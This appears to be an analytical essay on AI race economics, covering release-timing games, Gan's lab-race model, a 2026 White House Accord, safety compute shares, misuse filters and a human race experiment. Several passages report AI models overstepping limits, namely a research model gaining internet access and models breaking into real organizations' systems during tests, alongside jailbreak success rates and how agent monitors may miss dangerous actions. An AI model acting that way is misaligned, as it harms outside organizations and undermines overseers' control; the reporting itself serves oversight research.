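Suppose each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm with the market to itself earns 1 in each of two periods from a safe system, and loses 5 on an unsafe one before withdrawing it. The two systems' risks have a correlation of 0.5, and private tests are perfect. Each firm would earn 0.44 if both waited and 0.34 if both released now.

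If a firm that released early could keep 60 percent of the later market, both firms would wait. At 80 percent, both would release now, whatever each expected the other to do. At 70 percent, both waiting and both releasing now would be equilibria, and the firms might release too early only because each feared that the other would.

With weaker tests and more similar systems, the firms may wait longer than is in their own interest. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that both systems are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. Tests catch 70 percent of unsafe systems, and an early firm keeps 60 percent of the later market.

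| | B releases now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases now | A: 0.13, B: 0.13 | A: −0.05, B: 0.30 |
| A waits | A: 0.30, B: −0.05 | A: 0.06, B: 0.06 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whether or not its rival releases, because a rival's release would show whether the firm's own system was safe without the firm having to release it. So both wait, although both would earn more if both released now. But when a disaster would greatly harm other people, Choi and colleagues find that society is usually better off if neither releases early.

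A test can be too weak to be worth waiting for. A firm without rivals that values both periods equally never delays release for a test that catches less than half of unsafe systems. In the example, such a firm would release its system immediately if it thought the chance of the system being unsafe was below 29 percent, and would otherwise never release it.

### One lab's restraint and a common rule

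A common rule binds every firm at once, which removes the fear of falling behind. In Gan's model of a race between three labs, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, but it would last 69 months under the common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff.

The rule nearly bans capability research, cutting its share of each lab's compute from 50 percent to 0.06 percent. The period still only about quadruples because total compute keeps doubling every six months. A rule that could delay the labs by no more than a year would leave research with 7.7 percent of compute and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, whereas the full rule would lower it to about 6 percent.

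If only one lab slows down, the other two keep racing and respond only partly.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Research share its rivals choose | Risk if one lab is restrained | Risk if all three are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, one lab's restraint reduces risk by less than a third as much as the same limit would if it bound every lab. A voluntary promise by all three would also be unstable. At the common speed, another month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 points, but a lab acting alone would accept that delay only for a reduction of 8.3 points. Each lab would therefore want to speed up again, and doing so secretly would still improve its chance of winning. An effective rule needs a way to detect and deter cheating.

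The best common speed also depends on how productive safety research is. If it were a quarter less productive, the labs' best common research share would fall to 0.01 percent, and if it were twice as productive, the share would rise to about 2 percent. The best pace is therefore slower when safety research is weaker, unless it is so weak that the labs learn nothing by waiting.

Gan's rule is best for the labs but may not be best for society, because it leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better models and what outsiders would lose in a catastrophe. It may also conflict with competition law, which generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back. Gan notes that US authorities judge qualifying joint work on standards by its effects, and argues for treating rules on safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output.

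### Publishing every discovery

Labs would reach the same speed without a rule if they published all their capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would take into account the whole danger its research creates, because its discoveries would speed up every lab. In Gan's baseline, labs put 0.33 percent of compute into research if only the contest is removed, but an average of 0.06 percent under full publication, the same as under the common rule.

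If labs published late or only in part, some of the contest would return, and labs would need a reason to publish at all. Gan's model covers only the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, so it leaves out people who would use published research to do harm.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, together with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. According to Gan, it asks each company for four layers of oversight:

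- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering doing so.

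Even if the four layers were compulsory, each company would still decide how fast to develop, and in Gan's model each would gain as much as before from going faster. The accord can reduce risk only through the companies' safety work.

The outside auditors could do more if they told rivals how far each company's unreleased models had advanced. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, such disclosure makes it easier for firms to keep to a safe pace, but Fudenberg and Koh show that faster news can undermine an agreement to stop when firms hardly trust each other. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn little from the audits.

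The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could use those meetings to discuss a common limit on speed, but the meetings may attract the attention of competition authorities even if the companies discuss only safety controls.

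## What firms spend, what it buys, and how people behave in races

Gan's model assumes that the lab spends 5 percent of its compute on safety. Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

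The two percentages have different denominators. Gan's 5 percent is a share of all compute, including the chips that serve customers, while Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of R&D compute only. In Gan's lab, 55 percent of compute goes to R&D, so safety's 5 percent of the total is 9 percent of R&D compute. If Anthropic split its compute between R&D and customers in the same proportions, its 6 percent would be 3.3 percent of the total.

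### What a safety share includes

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes categories that companies could use to report their compute, and illustrates the categories with invented numbers for one company.

| Use of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| R&D that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2% |
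| R&D with minimal benefit to capabilities | 4% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the R&D in the fourth row is safety research, the company could truthfully report that safety takes 6 percent of its R&D compute or 4 percent of all its compute. If it also counted the classifiers, it could report 8 percent of all its compute.

The answer also depends on how the company classifies research that serves both purposes. Dean and Larsen would count anything that helps capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a detailed definition and would rather label harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. A strict definition makes sense for a rule meant to slow AI progress, but it would understate safety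 effort. A company that counted dual-purpose research as safety could report a much higher safety share without changing how it uses its chips.

Compute shares also leave out salaries, which matter more for safety research than for training. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that the share doesn't directly represent its overall effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic project in which nine AI agents worked on a safety research problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in a week. This was one task with a clear score, so it doesn't show that safety research in general is cheap.

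### Why the share doesn't give a dollar figure

Multiplying the 6 percent by Anthropic's spending gives very different amounts depending on which spending figure is used. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the company's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went to training models. Six percent is about $580 million of the total or $250 million of the training spending. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and 6 percent of that is $48 billion.

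None of these is an estimate of safety spending. The first two apply data from one week in July 2026 to the previous year. Anthropic's revenue was $4.5 billion that year, but Mowshowitz reports $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. The $9.7 billion also includes staff and the cost of serving customers, and commitments are promises of future spending, partly on chips for customers. A usable estimate would need the cost of R&D compute for the same period as the July data, plus safety staff's pay.

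A single week's figure can also be unrepresentative. If a large training run doubled capability research the following week and safety work stayed the same, the safety share would fall from 6 to about 3 percent.

Applying Anthropic's share to another company would be worse still. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent for safety covered only the compute it had secured by then. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, 20 percent of the 2023 total would be about 2 percent of the total two years later. The team's actual share may have been even lower. Kahn (2024), in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the team meant to receive the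 compute never got close to the promised 20 percent, according to people familiar with its work.

Outsiders can't easily check what companies say about their own chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports that independent auditors verify. An auditor would have to confirm that the chips it can see are doing what the company says, and that the company has no other chips. Dean and Larsen think strong audits could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough to enforce a cap on capability research. But if the error is 6 percentage points of total compute, it is larger than the whole safety research share in their example.

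The 6 percent figure would not show, even if an audit confirmed it, whether a firm spends little because its safety measures are weak or because they work well and cost little.

### What safeguards stop and what they cost

Some of the clearest measurements of a safeguard's cost and effect come from filters against misuse. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested two smaller AI models that screen what users ask Anthropic's model and what it answers. Of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get dangerous answers, 86 percent succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4 percent against the protected one. The filters added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a later version that used 40 times less compute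 than the filter they started from and refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

These figures allow a rough version of the threshold calculation. Suppose a firm with $100 billion at stake spends $1 billion a year on running its models. The original filters would cost it $237 million. If they removed 95 percent of the risk of a ruinous misuse, they would pay for themselves when that risk was above about 0.25 percentage points a year. If the compute cost were 40 times lower, the figure would be about 0.006 points. (This ignores customers lost to wrongly refused requests.)

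So at least one measure is probably far above the spending threshold for the danger it addresses, but it does not reduce the other dangers. If misuse accounts for 1 percentage point of a 20 percent baseline risk, even a perfect filter leaves 19 percent. A firm can therefore have very effective safeguards against misuse and very weak ones against a model that escapes its control, and a single value of a does not show the difference.

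The laboratory result also overstates how well the filter would stop a determined person, because the 4.4 percent success rate is for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who made 16 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the filters in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels of the challenge.

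A filter also works only where the company turns it on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. If a tenth of dangerous requests came through an unfiltered route, a filter that stopped 95 percent of the rest would stop only 85.5 percent overall, and fewer if attackers knew about the route. Contractors are probably less likely than the public to misuse a model, so the lapse may have done little harm. Even so, Anthropic downgraded a verdict from February.

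Evidence on safeguards against a model's own behavior is harder to interpret. Anthropic runs a system that checks its AI agents' actions before they happen. It analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system reviews actions afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to human reviewers. Neither figure measures how many dangerous actions the monitors missed. The blocking rate would be low if agents rarely did anything dangerous, but also if the monitors rarely detected it.

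Tools that look inside a model might eventually help with this. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team is also shifting towards safety work that can pay off within 18 months, which makes sense if danger may come soon.

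None of these measurements comes close to showing how much each dollar of safety spending reduces the probability of disaster, which is the quantity the theoretical models use. Bengio and colleagues found that evidence from real use is limited. Evidence on long-term effects is likely to be even scarcer, because attackers learn and companies keep replacing their AI models. Gan's estimates of catastrophe risk come from a simulation, and tests of filters or monitors cannot confirm them.

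### A laboratory race

People's behavior in a race is easier to observe than the probability of a disaster. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, matched them into pairs, and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company developing a technology, and in every round both companies chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company one step forward. Unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and earned more money immediately. The race lasted nine rounds on average, but participants didn't know when it would end. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and a tie split the prize.

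Each unsafe choice also raised a company's risk of a setback that would wipe out all its earnings. The risk was proportional to the fraction of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Only a company that won or tied faced this risk. The experiment's payoffs give the following expected earnings for one company in a nine-round race.

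| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice, rival always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

If both companies are unsafe, they lose nothing at a maximum risk of 10 percent and nearly everything at 90 percent. Even at 90 percent, a single unsafe choice brings a large gain against a rival that stays safe, because the contest is extremely decisive, in the sense used earlier, and a lead of half a step wins the whole prize.

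Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected participants to be safer when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development often, and about equally often at the two risk levels. One reason may be that, as the table shows, raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent makes mutual recklessness much worse but lowers the reward for a single unsafe choice only from 103 to 99.

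The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices from the second round onward. The clearest was that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. For participants who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development themselves, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, that means a 65 percent chance of choosing unsafe development instead of 50 percent. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance alone (p = 0.002).

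The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both companies had chosen safe development, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it rose to 0.113 when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. For participants who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimates instead imply that unsafe choices became slightly more likely the further ahead they were.

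The rules may also explain part of this. A company that loses the race faces no risk of a setback, so a participant who expects to lose can choose unsafe development and collect the extra money without added risk. Participants who took risks when behind may have been afraid of losing, as Fernández Domingos and Han suggest, or may have noticed that the risk no longer applied to them.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulate a population in which people copy whichever strategies earn most. When the maximum risk is low, unsafe development always wins out. At 60 percent, the favored strategy is to begin unsafely and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it is to begin safely and then copy the rival. These results broadly match the experiment, but only if the simulated people have a very weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often choose at random. The simulation therefore illustrates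 how copying could sustain unsafe behavior, but it doesn't prove that participants reasoned this way.

The experiment suggests that people react more to what a rival does than to a large change in their own risk. It can't show how much of the danger competition causes, because every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han add that the links between one round and the next may not be causal, since each choice depends on everything that came before.

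AI companies may behave differently from these participants. A setback in the experiment hurt only the company that suffered it, whereas much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. Losing the experimental money is also far less serious than bankruptcy or death. Executives have weeks to decide and advisers to consult, which may make them calmer than someone choosing on a screen, but they also have far more to gain from winning.

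### What firms' decisions reveal about their motives

Firms' past decisions show what they were willing to give up for safety, but several motives can lead to the same decision. These motives differ mainly in what should make a firm more careful.

| If a firm responds mainly to | It should become more careful when |
|---|---|
| the private return on safety measures | the measures improve, or the danger to the firm turns out to be larger |
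| the fear of losing market position | rivals slow down too, or fall far behind |
| concern for other people | outsiders have more to lose, even if no customer or court would notice |
| regulation | a rule takes effect or becomes more likely |

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the late summer of 2026. Axios (2026) reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI (2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

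We can put rough limits on the cost of the second pause. In Gan's model, a lab that falls a month behind its rivals loses 2.75 percent of its expected value, so an 11-day delay would cost it about 1 percent. OpenAI spends $50 billion a year on compute, or about $1.5 billion every 11 days. The pause probably cost less than either figure suggests, because the company could use many of the chips for customers or other research during that time.

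A firm that cared only about its own money might have paused too. A model that reaches the internet can break into other companies' systems, which could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and the incident gave OpenAI reason to think such a break-in more likely than before. Politics may also have mattered, since OpenAI's chief executive signed the White House Accord while the pause was still in force. Genuine concern about safety would explain the decision just as well. The pauses do count against the most pessimistic view of competition, that a leading firm can't stop for even a week or two unless its rivals stop too, but they are weak evidence about whether OpenAI would stop for a year.

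Anthropic's response to a similar problem is slightly more informative. It halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, 2026, and the next day identified incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests. It informed the three affected organizations on July 27, and two of them hadn't detected the activity themselves, according to The Signal, a newsletter. Silence could have hurt the company far more than disclosure did if the incidents had come out later, though a company that cared only about its reputation might still have been tempted to say nothing. Halting evaluations also costs less than halting training, at least until the company wants to release a model it hasn't finished testing.

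Anthropic's plans fit the lost-position explanation more closely. The company won't slow down alone, but by Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, it will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do. We would expect a firm that fears falling behind to accept precautions that slow it only a little and to want a common rule for those that slow it a lot. Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research, though a company may present itself to investors as more commercially minded than it is.

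Shareholder pressure is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's behavior than it would be for most companies'. Anthropic's founders will jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company will be able to elect a majority of its board. The company's leaders would therefore have some freedom to give up profit for safety. If they still won't slow down alone, they may believe that doing so wouldn't help while others continue, or they may want to win.

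That second possibility is hard to dismiss. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* quotes someone who has talked at length with the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and who calls all three "very competitive". According to this person, each wants to get there first himself and thinks the world would be safest if he did. This is the saviour premium again, and at most one of the three can be right. Sharing the prize money might not reduce this ambition.

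Staff have also asked for a common approach. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The letter is evidence that concern about speed is common inside the companies. But signing a letter is much easier than slowing down, so it doesn't show how much the signatories would sacrifice if their employer had to act alone.

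A coordinated slowdown would provide a better test. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures, including those on compute, to shift if firms coordinated on pace. Suppose firms agreed to limit their pace without setting a minimum for safety work, and no better safety measures appeared at the same time. If compute for safety then rose sharply, fear of falling behind had probably been holding it down. If it barely changed, the more likely explanations would be that the available measures don't reduce risk enough to justify more compute, or that safety research doesn't need it.
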